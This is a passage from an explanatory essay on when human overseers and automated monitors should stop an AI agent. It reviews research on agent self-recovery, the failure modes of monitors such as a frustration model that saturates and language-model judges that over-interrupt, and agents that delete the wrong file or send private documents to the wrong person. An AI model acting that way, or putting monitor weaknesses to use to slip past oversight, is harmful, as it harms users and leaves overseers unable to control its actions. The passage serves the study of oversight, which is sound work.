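AlphaGo also rated the move as unusual. Envisioning's *Move 37* reports that one part of the program put the probability of a human player choosing it at about one in 10,000. This figure measures only how unusual the move was, much as the commentators' surprise did, but people sometimes mistake it for the program's estimate of its chance of winning.

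Discomfort is a better guide to mistakes when the system is worse than its overseer. In the worked example, 60% of harmful actions and 3% of correct ones caused discomfort. Suppose a better system often finds good methods that its overseer wouldn't have thought of, so that 15% of its correct actions cause discomfort. The likelihood ratio then falls from 20 to 4, even though harmful actions cause discomfort as often as before.

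An overseer should not trust a strong system every time it seems confident. In the fourth game, which AlphaGo lost, Lee's 78th move surprised the commentators and AlphaGo answered it with a mistake. Demis Hassabis, the head of the AlphaGo team, explained in WGBH's *After three losses master Go player scores a win against computer* (2016) that the program still estimated its chance of winning at around 70%, and that the estimate collapsed only at move 87.

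Sometimes even a system's makers can't tell whether an odd action was a mistake. In *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (2016), Google describes an early move in the fifth game that seemed to be an error but may have been a good new idea. AlphaGo won that game too. People remember move 37 because it was both alarming and successful, so it shows that odd actions can be right but not how often they are.

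### When checking is cheap

Nobody could check move 37 quickly, because judging it meant working out how the rest of the game might go. Some odd results are much easier to check. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous old problem in algebra. Monash Lens recounts that he announced it in a casual social media post. He had found the counterexample with the AI model Claude Fable 5.

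The conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which use polynomial formulas to turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length. A quantity called the Jacobian determinant shows whether such a map can be reversed near a given point, which is possible when the determinant isn't zero. According to the conjecture, a map whose determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere can be reversed as a whole. The counterexample is the map that turns (x, y, z) into these three numbers:

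(1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

2x − 3x²y − x³z

The map's determinant is −2 everywhere, but the points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all give the same result, (−1/4, 0, 0). The map can't be reversed because you can't tell from the result which point it came from.

The mathematician Terence Tao calls this "an extremely quick verification" in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026). He also explains that the example looks so implausible because the determinant of a map this size could have had about 1,300 non-constant terms, all of which have to vanish. A brute-force search would have been very unlikely to find such a map.

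A mathematician could reasonably have felt that the announcement of a counterexample was wrong, since the problem had resisted so many people for so long. *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere* (Cook, 2026) describes an AI model making this mistake. When Cook asked Claude whether most mathematicians had believed the conjecture before the counterexample appeared, Claude answered that no counterexample existed and that the problem was still open.

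But anyone who doubted the example could do the arithmetic. On the day of the announcement, Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) also checked it with Isabelle, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. When a check takes almost no effort and is almost never wrong, an overseer should run it instead of relying on whether the action felt wrong.

A short calculation settles whether the map is a counterexample, but most of an agent's actions are harder to check. Software tests cover only the behaviour somebody thought to test, and no calculation can show whether the user would have wanted an email sent.

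### Errors that agents correct themselves

In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied how often agents fix their own mistakes. They collected 1,259 traces (step-by-step records of an agent's work) and found 1,403 errors in them. Agents running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2.5 did desktop tasks such as editing spreadsheets, and an agent running on GPT-5 worked on websites.

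Two language models first labelled the errors independently. Three student researchers then checked every label against the trace, and re-examined the whole trace together when the models disagreed. The students could see the models' labels while they checked, which may have swayed them.

The agents recovered from 725 of the 1,403 errors without outside help. They fixed 54.8% of errors on desktop tasks (659 of 1,202) and 32.8% on web tasks (66 of 201). In one trace, an agent looking for a flight typed "SEA" into the browser's address bar instead of the departure field. It noticed the mistake one step later, and three steps after that it reopened the airline's site to restart the search.

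Agents usually recovered quickly, with a median of two steps on desktop tasks and three on web tasks, but the slowest recoveries took 78 and 48 steps respectively. Agents tended to notice the problem within about a step, so the delay usually came afterward. In 172 of the 725 recoveries, the agent never visibly noticed the error. For example, an agent might switch uselessly between two product pages for a while and then choose the right product.

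An overseer who knows that something has gone wrong on a desktop task can learn a fair amount by waiting. The agent never fixes about 45% of errors. Within two steps, it has fixed at least half of the errors it will ever fix, so an error that is still there after two steps has at least about a 62% chance of never being fixed. Waiting is useful only if two more steps can't do much damage.

The agents' ability to recover varied considerably:

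| Model (desktop tasks) | Traces | Errors | Share self-recovered | Lasting errors per trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 304 | 588 | 45.6% | 1.05 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 339 | 343 | 65.9% | 0.35 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 343 | 271 | 60.9% | 0.31 |

The newer Claude model made fewer errors than the older one and fixed more of those it made. These models predate the current ones, which probably recover more often, so an overseer shouldn't apply the 54.8% figure to a current agent without checking it.

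Duan and colleagues also suggest that recovering from one error helps an agent with later ones. After an agent recovered from an error, it fixed 76.0% of later errors of the same type, but only 47.5% of later errors of other types. This is weak evidence that the agent learned anything, because some types of error are easier to fix, and an agent that has already fixed one error is likely to be facing one of the easier types.

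### Recovering isn't the same as doing no harm

An error counted as recovered once the agent had removed it or found a valid way around it. By that standard, an agent that deleted the wrong file and finished the task without it could count as having recovered, although the file would still be gone. So could an agent that sent a private document to the wrong person and then to the right one. The study didn't measure how much harm the errors did before the agents fixed them.

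Agents completed only 60.0% of tasks even when they recovered from every recorded error. They completed 18.0% when they recovered from only some errors and 20.6% when they recovered from none, so partial recovery was no better than none. An overseer who sees an agent fix one mistake shouldn't assume that it will complete the task.

### Predicting which errors will last

Knowing at once whether an error will last would help an overseer. Duan and colleagues built a system, ReCoF, to predict this from the task's goal and up to five recent steps, ending with the error. The steps include the agent's recorded reasoning and actions, and screenshots where available.

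ReCoF uses several small classifiers, trained on earlier errors with known outcomes, that each estimate how likely a new error is to last. A language model also reads the recent steps and gives a yes-or-no verdict on whether the agent will recover. A final formula combines the estimates with the verdict, and weights each estimate differently depending on the verdict. It also accounts for which model the agent runs on, because some models recover more often than others.

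The test used 238 errors from desktop tasks that ReCoF had not seen in training. The main measure was macro-F1, which rewards a system for identifying both lasting and recoverable errors and has a maximum of 100%. ReCoF scored 73.5% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (4.8 points above the best rival method for that model), 74.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (1.3 points above) and 73.0% for Kimi K2.5 (11.3 points above). The 1.3-point lead is smaller than the usual variation between repeated runs of ReCoF, so it may be due to chance.

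The paper's figures imply that ReCoF was right about 75% of the time, while always predicting recovery would have been right about 61% of the time. Its warnings that an error would last have a likelihood ratio of about 3.3. An overseer who followed ReCoF would have stepped in on about 95 of the 238 errors, including 30 that the agent would have fixed, and would have left 29 lasting errors alone. Its predictions are useful, but not accurate enough to rely on when a lasting error would be serious.

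The test was also easier than an overseer's job, because the researchers told ReCoF where each error was. The study can't show how often an odd-looking action is correct, because every case in it was a confirmed error. Duan and colleagues also didn't try any interventions, so we don't know whether a person who stepped in would have rescued the tasks that the agents failed, or whether interrupting an agent that was about to recover would have made things worse.

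### Do people override well?

Taking over helps only if the overseer does better than the system would have. Researchers have studied this question for longer with simpler systems, such as statistical prediction models.

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, ran five studies with 2,367 participants. In three, people predicted how well business students had done on their course. In the other two, they ranked American states by number of airline passengers. A statistical model made the same predictions from the same information. In four studies, some participants first watched the model make predictions and saw the right answers, while others didn't. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's predictions or a person's, usually their own.

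The model was better throughout. The human predictions had 15–29% more error for the students and 90–97% more for the airline passengers. Yet participants who had seen the model at work were less likely to choose it. Across the five studies, 83% of those who saw the model and a person side by side saw the model do better, and even they chose it less often than people who hadn't seen it perform. (In one of the four studies that allowed this comparison, the difference could have been chance.)

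People seem to forgive their own mistakes more readily than a model's. In the first study, confidence in the model averaged 3.04 out of 5 among people who had seen no predictions and 2.49 among those who had seen the model's predictions. Participants' confidence in themselves barely depended on whether they had seen their own errors, which were larger than the model's.

Unrealistic expectations may be part of the reason. In the largest study, people who hadn't seen the model at work expected it to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it got six. An overseer who expects an agent to be nearly perfect may similarly take an ordinary mistake as a sign that the agent is broken.

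Other studies found that people trusted automation too much. Both results can be true, because Dietvorst's participants saw the right answer after every prediction and so couldn't overlook the model's errors, whereas many of an agent's errors go unnoticed. Aversion also isn't universal. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found in six experiments that ordinary people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm.

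In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst and colleagues found that people are more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its predictions, even slightly. This doesn't show that their changes improve the predictions.

### Hiring managers and judges

People who override a system at work often have information that it lacks, so they might do better than volunteers in an experiment. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) examined this at 15 companies that employed low-skilled service workers. The companies introduced a job test at different times across 131 locations, and managers could ignore its recommendations.

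A version of *Discretion in Hiring* reports that new employees stayed about 15% longer once a location had a hiring test. When managers had similar applicants to choose from, those who overruled the test more often ended up with worse hires. If they had overruled it mainly because they knew something useful, their hires should have been better. The main measure was how long people stayed, though, and a manager might reasonably prefer a very good worker who leaves early.

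In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang analysed 37,855 bail decisions by 62 judges in an American city. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk of missing court or being arrested again before trial, then recommended release or detention. The judges overrode 12% of its recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain.

A strict judge and a lenient one will have different results even if they judge risk equally well. The researchers therefore compared each judge's results with those the algorithm would have had if it had released the same share of defendants. They couldn't observe what detained defendants would have done, so they estimated it from the records of judges who released nearly everyone in a given risk group. This works because the court assigned cases to judges almost at random.

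On average, the rate of missed court dates and new arrests was 2.4 percentage points (about 15%) higher than it would have been under the algorithm. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of judges made overrides that were no better than random.

### What sets the better judges apart

The better judges had no more experience than the others, and they overrode the algorithm about as often and for similar defendants. They were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

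The better and weaker judges differed mainly in how they used information the algorithm didn't have. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to the defendant's mental health, drug use and finances, while the others gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also relied too much on details that predict little, such as an address in another state.

The weaker judges were also more easily swayed by unrelated events. After hearing a case in which a defendant on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent crime, they released fewer of the other defendants who came before them. A chart in NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024) shows their release rate falling by as much as 12 percentage points. The better judges showed no such drop. An overseer who has just read about another company's agent deleting a database could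 easily make the same mistake as the weaker judges.

A court would have trouble using these results to decide which judges to trust, because most of the estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to show who is in the best 10%, even though many of the judges had decided hundreds of cases. A company with a few dozen overrides per overseer would have even less precise estimates.

### Combining people and AI

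A larger body of evidence comes from experiments in which people worked with AI. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input.

"When combinations of humans and AI are useful" reports differences in performance in standard deviations, where 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. People working with AI did better than people working alone by 0.64, but worse than the better of the two, person or AI, by 0.23. When people were better alone, working with AI improved their performance by 0.46, but when the AI was better alone, adding a person reduced its performance by 0.54.

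Two tasks from a study by Cabrera and colleagues illustrate the pattern:

| Task | AI alone | Person alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying birds in photos | 73% | 81% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to rely on their own judgement. Someone who is right about hotel reviews only 55% of the time, barely better than chance, is probably no better at noticing when the AI is wrong. This suggests that overrides will do more harm as agents become better at the task than their overseers.

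The experiments may understate how well people can do. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the analysis and found that only 10 included conditions in which participants learned the right answers as they went along. Human-AI combinations tended to do worse than the better partner alone without that feedback (by 0.17) and better with it (by 0.12). Neither figure is clearly different from zero, and no study varied the feedback to test its effect. But the pattern makes sense, because people can hardly learn when to overrule an AI if nobody tells them when it was wrong.

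Many of these studies measure accuracy, which counts a miss and a false alarm as equally bad, so they provide limited evidence about stopping dangerous actions. An overseer who prevented a few very harmful misses could be worth having even if the combined system became less accurate. This objection applies less to the results for judges, because the comparison at equal release rates already accounts for how cautious each judge was.

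### The missing figure

No one seems to have measured how often current agents turn out to be right when their actions alarm their overseers. Anthropic's figures for how often users interrupt Claude Code don't show whether the interruptions were justified. *When to Intervene?* covers only confirmed errors. Most of the evidence on overrides comes from systems that make a single prediction.

The share of odd-looking actions that are right is risky to guess, because it depends heavily on how often the system is wrong. That error rate could also affect whether the same overseer seems jumpy or perceptive. In the worked example, about 98% of the actions that caused discomfort were correct. If one action in 10 were wrong, which might be realistic when "wrong" includes small slips, only about 31% of the actions that caused discomfort would be correct.

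Researchers can't use records of past interventions to measure how often odd-looking actions are right. When an overseer halts an action, nobody finds out what it would have done, just as nobody finds out whether a detained defendant would have come to court. For software agents, researchers could instead copy the agent's workspace, let the alarming action run there, and ask reviewers who don't know which actions caused alarm to judge the results. They would also need to include some actions that alarmed nobody, for comparison. The method wouldn't work for a driverless car, or for an agent whose actions affect people outside the copy.

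## Can people agree, or a machine detect, when to step in?

Running an alarming action in a copy of the workspace would show what the action does, but someone would still have to judge whether an overseer should have stopped it. If competent people disagree about that, records of when people stepped in are a poor guide to when they should have. They are also poor training data for an AI monitor, which can't reliably match a judgement that people don't make consistently.

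### Three people and one coding run

Modgil (2026), in *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing*, asked three annotators to mark the actions in one coding agent's run at which somebody should have stepped in. The agent took 56 actions to fix a bug in an astronomy library and struggled for much of the middle of the run before succeeding.

The annotators worked separately, using the same written rubric. It listed three reasons to intervene, though intervention was meant to be the exception. An agent should *pause* if it was about to do something destructive or repeat a failing approach, *reflect* if it was continuing without considering alternatives, and *clarify* if it was confused but acting as if it were certain.

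Annotator A flagged 8 actions, B flagged 6 and C flagged 15. A and B shared three flags, A and C shared three others, and B and C shared none, so no action got flags from all three. If each annotator had placed their flags at random, we would expect about 4.6 shared flags across the three pairs, and there were six.

Modgil measures this with Krippendorff's alpha, which compares how often annotators disagreed with how often they would have disagreed if someone had shuffled their labels:

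alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance).

Krippendorff's alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Any two annotators disagreed about an action 27.38% of the time, compared with 28.74% if the labels were shuffled, so alpha was 0.047. Krippendorff's threshold for tentatively relying on labels is 0.667. The annotators agreed 73% of the time, but mostly because they both left an action unflagged.

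B and C seem to have had different ideas of what trouble looks like, since none of B's six flags were among C's 15. If all three annotators had seen the same signs of trouble and C had only used a looser criterion, C's flags should have included all of B's. B and C also differed about the remedy, with C choosing "clarify" for 13 of the 15 actions and B mostly choosing "reflect".

This result rests on only three people and one run. Annotators A and B agreed moderately well (0.35 on Cohen's kappa, a similar measure for two people), so a different third annotator might have changed the result. The task was also hard to explain. One annotator at first marked 53 of the 56 actions as needing clarification, and Modgil discarded those labels and asked for a second attempt.

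The test was also strict. If one annotator flagged action 42 and another flagged action 43, that counted as two disagreements, although stepping in at either point would have been much the same. And because the agent fixed the bug by itself, every intervention the annotators chose between may have been unnecessary, leaving no right moment to find. Modgil concludes that the timing of interventions is a "low-reliability construct". That fits this run, but it should be tested on many more, including failed ones, before anyone accepts it in general.

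### Do nurses agree any better?

The nurses at the Mayo Clinic look much more consistent. Romero-Brufau and colleagues report that in 611 cases where a senior nurse scored the same patient as the bedside nurse, the two agreed 93% of the time on whether the patient was deteriorating.

However, the 93% isn't corrected for chance, so it should be compared with the coding annotators' 73% raw agreement, not their chance-corrected 0.047. At the start of a shift, nurses judged only about 2.3% of patients to be deteriorating. Two nurses who picked out that share of patients at random would agree about 96% of the time, because they would both say "not deteriorating" about nearly everyone. The senior nurses may have scored a sicker group. If 10% of those patients were deteriorating, chance agreement would be 82%, and 93% would be respectable, with a kappa of about 0.6. The paper doesn't report what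 share of them were deteriorating, so we can't tell whether 93% is better than chance.

Some studies of AI agents do find high agreement after correcting for chance. In *Human Interventions as Labels*, Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe (2026) built a small office task in which an agent sometimes asks an unnecessary question. For example, when told to send the draft addressed to Sam, it asks which draft, although only one is addressed to Sam. They used a written rule to determine when an overseer should intervene, and people who judged the same cases without seeing the rule's results agreed with it almost perfectly.

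For *Failure as a Process* (2026), two people independently labelled the same 1,184 failed coding runs, noting details such as where the chain of errors began and what caused it. They agreed well, but both started from the same language-model draft, which probably made their answers more alike. *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) uses 14 written triggers to sort agents' actions into ones to execute, ask about or refuse, and reports 92% human agreement on its test cases.

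| Judgement | Agreement | Corrected for chance? |
|---|---|---|
| Which actions in a successful run needed intervention (Modgil) | 0.05 (73% uncorrected) | Yes |
| Whether a patient was deteriorating (Romero-Brufau and colleagues) | 93% | No |
| What went wrong in a failed run (*Failure as a Process*) | 0.78–0.94 | Yes |
| Whether an agent's question was unnecessary (Zavattari and colleagues) | 0.90–0.97 | Yes |

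The most likely reason for the difference is that some of these questions have answers people can find. Either there is one draft addressed to Sam or there isn't, and a run that failed must have gone wrong somewhere. Nurses also judge a patient's condition, which may last for hours, and don't have to pick the exact minute to call for help. They have shared signs to look for, such as the 37 that Douw and colleagues collected, while people who supervise coding agents don't yet have such a list.

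If this is right, overseers will agree more about whether a run is going wrong than about whether this is the moment to stop it. But if they wait for a clear sign of trouble, they may often agree too late to save the run. In half of the 1,184 failed runs, the agent made its decisive error by step 7 and was past recovery at around step 12, but the first visible failure came only at around step 16.

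### A monitor that models frustration

Modgil had set out to build a detector, and tested four kinds of automatic trigger on the same coding run:

- **Levels of modelled emotion.** A program called HEART tracks 18 emotions that a human developer might feel in the agent's place, each from 0 to 1. One trigger calls for a pause when frustration reaches 0.7, and two others watch confusion and the sum of five negative emotions.
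- **Emotion combined with recent history.** One of these triggers fires when the agent makes the same tool call three times in five actions and gets at least two errors.
- **Wording.** These triggers search the agent's written reasoning for signs such as hedging or going round in circles.
- **A language model as judge.** The model reads each action with the annotators' rubric and decides whether to intervene.

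The emotion levels failed because, in each of five runs, frustration passed 0.7 between the 12th and 21st action and stayed above it until the end. The three triggers based on levels therefore fired on 39% to 83% of actions. In the run that people had labelled, the frustration trigger fired on 73% of actions, while the annotators flagged between 11% and 27%. Modgil called this the "State Saturation Trap" and attributed it to the agents, which apparently never calmed down by taking a break or asking for help, as a frustrated person would.

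Modgil's own erratum shows that this explanation was wrong. HEART is supposed to let emotions fade with time, but the program that replayed the runs set the time between actions to zero, so nothing faded. The part that turned the agent's behaviour into emotions also had no rule that could lower frustration. Language that suggested recovery appeared in 21 of the 218 steps Modgil checked, but the monitor couldn't respond to it. The agents' apparent failure to recover came from the monitor, whose frustration score could only rise. The agreement between annotators is unaffected, since it didn't involve HEART.

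In a follow-up, *Bistable by Construction* (2026), Modgil repaired the clock and replayed 20 runs with different gaps between actions. The frustration trigger still fired constantly when the gap was one second or less. With a gap of a minute, frustration reached the threshold in only one of the 20 runs, and with longer gaps it never did. Modelled frustration halves in about 150 seconds, a rate chosen to suit people. It therefore builds up when an agent makes errors in quick succession, but fades too much between a slow agent's errors to reach the threshold.

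The same behaviour can set off a permanent alarm or none at all, depending only on how quickly the agent works. In five short debugging runs by a small model, the typical gap was 1.5 seconds, which puts the monitor in constant alarm. Larger models work more slowly. Many production monitors use running averages that fade over a fixed number of seconds, so Modgil's result is a good reason to check them against the agent's real pace.

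Counting errors per action instead of per second made the monitor unaffected by speed, but the version Modgil tested still fired about 26 times a run. Letting it fire only when frustration first rose past the threshold, and not again until frustration had fallen well below it, cut the alarms to between zero and three. These alarms still didn't come when the annotators thought somebody should step in. Modgil takes this as further evidence that human timing is too unreliable to predict, but only one run was labelled, so it could equally mean that modelled frustration is a poor sign of trouble.

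### Language models as judges of timing

The language model judges were too quiet or too erratic. A small model, GPT-5.4-mini, read all 56 actions and never called for an intervention. The larger GPT-5.4 hardly ever did when it saw only the agent's last three thoughts, but given the whole run so far, it called for reflection on 32% of actions. Claude was fairly active either way. (This contradicts the paper's statement that the larger models needed the whole run before they flagged anything.)

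Modgil scored the judges against one annotator using F1, which combines the share of a judge's flags that matched the annotator's with the share of the annotator's flags that the judge found. The best judge in the final results scored 0.22 out of a maximum of 1. It had scored 0.55 in an earlier trial with the same set-up, when it raised six flags instead of 13, so these scores are very unstable.

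The judges' scores look less bad when compared with how well the human annotators agree. Scored against each other in the same way, but ignoring which kind of intervention they chose, annotators A and B get 0.43, A and C get 0.26, and B and C get zero. The comparison is rough because the judges also had to match the kind of intervention, but a judge that scores 0.22 isn't obviously worse at this than a person.

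Language models sometimes interrupt too readily. In *AI Assistants Overassist* (Teo, Jain and colleagues, 2026), models played a teacher watching a simulated student reason through a problem, and saw the reasoning 50 characters at a time. They stepped in on 90% of problems, after seeing 18% of the reasoning on average. GPT-5.2 interrupted the student on 98% of the problems it would have solved alone. When the models could see the student's full answer and whether it was right, they interrupted on fewer than 3% of the correct answers.

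Teo and colleagues also had 25 people play the teacher on brain teasers, and these people stepped in later and less often than the models did. It's not clear that the people were better at judging when to step in, because the student solved only 14% of the brain teasers unaided and so usually needed help. But when the models interrupted after a sentence or two, they clearly weren't responding to signs of trouble. Asking a model to teach probably makes it more likely to step in, and asking it whether to stop a fellow agent may make it less likely to. Anyone who uses a language model as an overseer should therefore measure its false alarms and misses with the exact prompt it will run on.

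### Predicting when stepping in would help

A monitor could learn when an intervention makes the task more likely to succeed, rather than when people would intervene. Whether an intervention helps has an answer even if people disagree about it. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When and How to Intervene*, trained small monitors for coding agents this way. The monitor, HiSentinel, checks each action before the agent carries it out. It can allow the action, send it back with advice, or pause and ask a person for something only they can provide.

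The training examples came from recorded runs. A large language model saw what happened after each action and judged whether stepping in beforehand would have helped the agent finish the task. It was told to leave imperfect actions alone if the agent was already recovering. People then audited the proposed interventions and rejected about a quarter. HiSentinel learned from these labels and from a "teacher" model that had also seen the outcomes. HiSentinel itself had to decide without knowing what would happen next.

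On 50 software tasks, one agent solved 15 alone and 22 with the larger version of the HiSentinel monitor. The monitor intervened 242 times. Zhao and colleagues judged 109 of those interventions (45%) beneficial, 106 neutral and 27 harmful. A rival method that gives feedback every five steps intervened 284 times, and three of those interventions were beneficial. It rescued one task but caused the agent to fail six that it would have solved. An untrained model of the same size as the monitor, asked to review each action, intervened 24 times, and only one of those interventions was beneficial.

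Versions of HiSentinel that raised fewer false alarms and missed more errors solved fewer tasks. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the agent can sometimes recognise a mistaken objection and carry on, while a missed error goes ahead. That fits the earlier point that an intervention that causes little disruption is worth making on weak evidence.

The gain is promising but may be smaller than it looks. The agent solved 18 tasks instead of 22 when the researchers changed how the monitor stored its intermediate calculations, which should have made almost no difference. With a stronger agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, the monitor raised the total from 30 to 33, which could easily be luck. The labels are also judgements about what would have happened, since nobody reran each step with and without an intervention.

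### Four styles of stepping in

People's habits differ even when they use the same agent. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (Huq, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces CowCorpus, a dataset of 400 recorded sessions in which 20 people worked alongside a web-browsing agent. Each person did ten set tasks, such as finding a cheap return flight from Phoenix to Miami, and ten of their own.

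They grouped the participants by how often they intervened, how much they did themselves, when they stepped in and whether they gave control back:

| Style | What the person does |
|---|---|
| Hands-off | Almost never intervenes |
| Hands-on | Intervenes often, usually late, and sometimes hands control back |
| Collaborative | Intervenes selectively and earlier, and nearly always hands control back |
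| Takeover | Intervenes rarely and late, then tends to finish the task alone |

The researchers told the grouping method to find four groups, and 20 people are too few to show that other users would fall into the same ones. The differences are still plausible, and so are the reasons people gave for stepping in. Some did so because the agent had clicked the wrong thing or was stuck in a loop. Others did so because it had broken a preference they hadn't mentioned, such as the brand of toothpaste they wanted. Two overseers who like different brands can rightly disagree about whether to interrupt the same purchase.

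Huq and colleagues then trained two models to predict at which steps a person would intervene. They report that training improved accuracy by 61.4 to 63.4 percentage points, but from a low base. Before training, the better model was right about only 24% of steps because it predicted far too many interventions. Afterwards it was right about 85%, the same as a model that never predicts an intervention, since people let about 85% of the test steps pass. Its F1 for spotting interventions was 0.30, compared with 0.26 for predicting one at every step, so it learned only a little about people's timing.

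Users still seemed to like an agent that asked for input only at the steps where the model predicted an intervention. Sixteen people rated it 36.8% higher on average than an earlier group had rated the ordinary version. But only four of the 16 had used both versions, and people were not randomly assigned to one or the other. They may also have liked the new version just because it asked less often. An agent that asked equally rarely but at random moments would have been a useful comparison.

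### What experience changes

Experienced supervisors might step in at better moments, but it's easy to mistake confidence for skill. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (Jiang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026), 27 people watched recordings of a simulated robot exploring four tunnels. They could intervene once per tunnel by giving the robot a point to drive to. The researchers then ran the simulation forward to measure how much of the tunnel the robot covered.

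The 11 novices intervened earlier than the others, often as soon as the robot stalled or came close to a wall. The five experienced operators waited until the robot was closer to being truly stuck, partly because they knew it sometimes freed itself. One intermediate participant gave it 10 to 20 seconds for that reason. On average, the robot covered no more ground after a novice intervened than it would have alone, but it did cover more when the more experienced groups intervened.

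Novices nevertheless rated their confidence at 7.0 out of 10, about the same as the experienced operators' 6.8. People with intermediate experience were the least confident, at 4.2. A third of the confidence ratings are missing, so these averages come from very few people. The analysis of timing also treats each person's four attempts as attempts by four different people, which makes the differences look more certain than they are.

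In one of the tunnels, the robot did better alone than with human help. It had no serious trouble until late in the run, when it chose a long tunnel it had already explored over a short one it hadn't. Few participants noticed, because a robot driving smoothly the wrong way doesn't attract attention as a stalling one does.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that experienced users of Claude Code, unlike the experienced robot operators, interrupt more often than new users, in about 9% of turns (the stretches of work between a user's messages) compared with about 5%. This may not mean they are more nervous, because they also use full automatic approval more often. People with fewer than 50 sessions switch it on in about 20% of sessions, and those with 750 sessions do so in more than 40%.

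Experienced users may interrupt more because they have better instincts for when they are needed, as Anthropic suggests, but they would also interrupt more if they had only become more impatient. Anthropic also notes that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input, and that the default settings push beginners towards approving each step. People who find the agent frustrating may also give up long before their 750th session, so the two groups aren't the same people at different stages.

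Many interruptions have little to do with discomfort. When Anthropic had Claude classify 500,000 of them, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%). In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some people had got enough help to continue alone (7%), wanted to do the next step themselves (7%) or had changed their minds (5%).

Fewer interruptions can also be a good sign, because a good overseer has less reason to interrupt an agent that makes fewer mistakes. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

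Some indirect evidence suggests that knowledgeable users handle trouble better. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 sessions and used Claude to rate how well each user understood the task. Among sessions that ran into trouble, 15% of experts' sessions ended in success confirmed by firm evidence, such as passing tests, compared with 4% of novices' sessions. Novices abandoned 19% of their troubled sessions without producing any code, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else.

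The report doesn't measure interruptions, and its expertise ratings are partly circular because Claude rated users as more expert if they tended to correct it and less expert if it tended to correct them. Users who successfully correct an agent are likely to get better results. Still, the expertise that mattered was knowledge of the task, not programming in general. An accountant who has never written Python may be the right person to notice that a script reconciles the books incorrectly.

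### Reading discomfort from the body

If people are inconsistent about when they step in, perhaps their bodies react more consistently. When someone sees a mistake, electrodes on the scalp can pick up a brain response called an error-related potential. In 2017, Salazar-Gomez and colleagues used this response to correct a robot while it sorted objects into one of two places. A person with no special training watched the robot choose, and a computer switched the robot's choice when it detected the error signal in the person's brain activity. When the computer misread the first signal and the robot made the wrong choice as a result, the person's brain often produced a second error signal, which was easier to recognise.

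Sorting objects suits this method well, because mistakes can be common, there is only one alternative, and switching costs almost nothing. Suppose a decoder recognises 80% of errors and wrongly reacts to 20% of correct choices, a likelihood ratio of 4. If the robot chooses wrongly 30% of the time, a signal means that it is wrong with a probability of about 63%, so switching makes sense. If an agent does harm once in 1,000 actions, the same signal raises the chance of harm only to about 0.4%, and the overseer would get roughly 200 false alarms for every 1,000 actions. (These figures are illustrative.)

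Researchers on automated driving have tried to detect discomfort from heart rate and from skin conductance, which rises as people sweat. Both can be recorded continuously without asking the rider anything, but they respond to arousal of every kind, including excitement, effort and a sudden noise. Even a perfect measure of discomfort would not show that the car had made a mistake. Riders using Su and Jia's button reported unease when their car correctly gave way to a pedestrian. A car could reasonably use such a signal to drive more gently, but it would be a bad reason to take over from the car.

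Bodily signals also depend on the person noticing something, consciously or not. When programmers approved faulty code in *Looks Fine to Me*, their heart activity and breathing were no different from when the code was correct. A sensor might still catch unease that an overseer is too busy or too embarrassed to act on, as with the nurses who hesitated to call for help.

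## When do written stop rules work better than judgement?

If competent overseers can't agree on when to step in, an obvious remedy is to write a rule beforehand. Airlines have done this for landings. Under long-standing guidance from the Flight Safety Foundation, an aircraft must be "stabilised" by 1,000 feet above the ground in cloud or poor visibility, and by 500 feet in clear weather. That means it is on the correct path and close to its target speed, descending at no more than about 1,000 feet a minute, with suitable engine power, the wheels and flaps set for landing and the checklists complete. If it fails any of these conditions below the set height, most airlines require the crew to go around (abandon the landing, climb away and try again).

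Blajev and Curtis (2017), in *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project*, report that up to 4% of landing approaches are unstable and that flight crews abandon only about 3% of those. At the 4% rate, 100,000 approaches would include about 4,000 unstable ones, and crews would abandon about 120 of them.

Ignoring the rule probably causes many accidents, though it's hard to say how many. Blajev and Curtis cite a finding that going around could have prevented 83% of runway excursions, in which an aircraft runs off the runway. They also estimate that going around could prevent 54% of all accidents, but that assumes the 83% applies to every approach and landing accident. If it applies only to runway excursions, which make up about a third of accidents, going around could prevent about 27% of all accidents. Going around also has risks. Crews report that about one in 10 go-arounds has a potentially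 hazardous outcome, such as exceeding the aircraft's performance limits.

### Why pilots carry on

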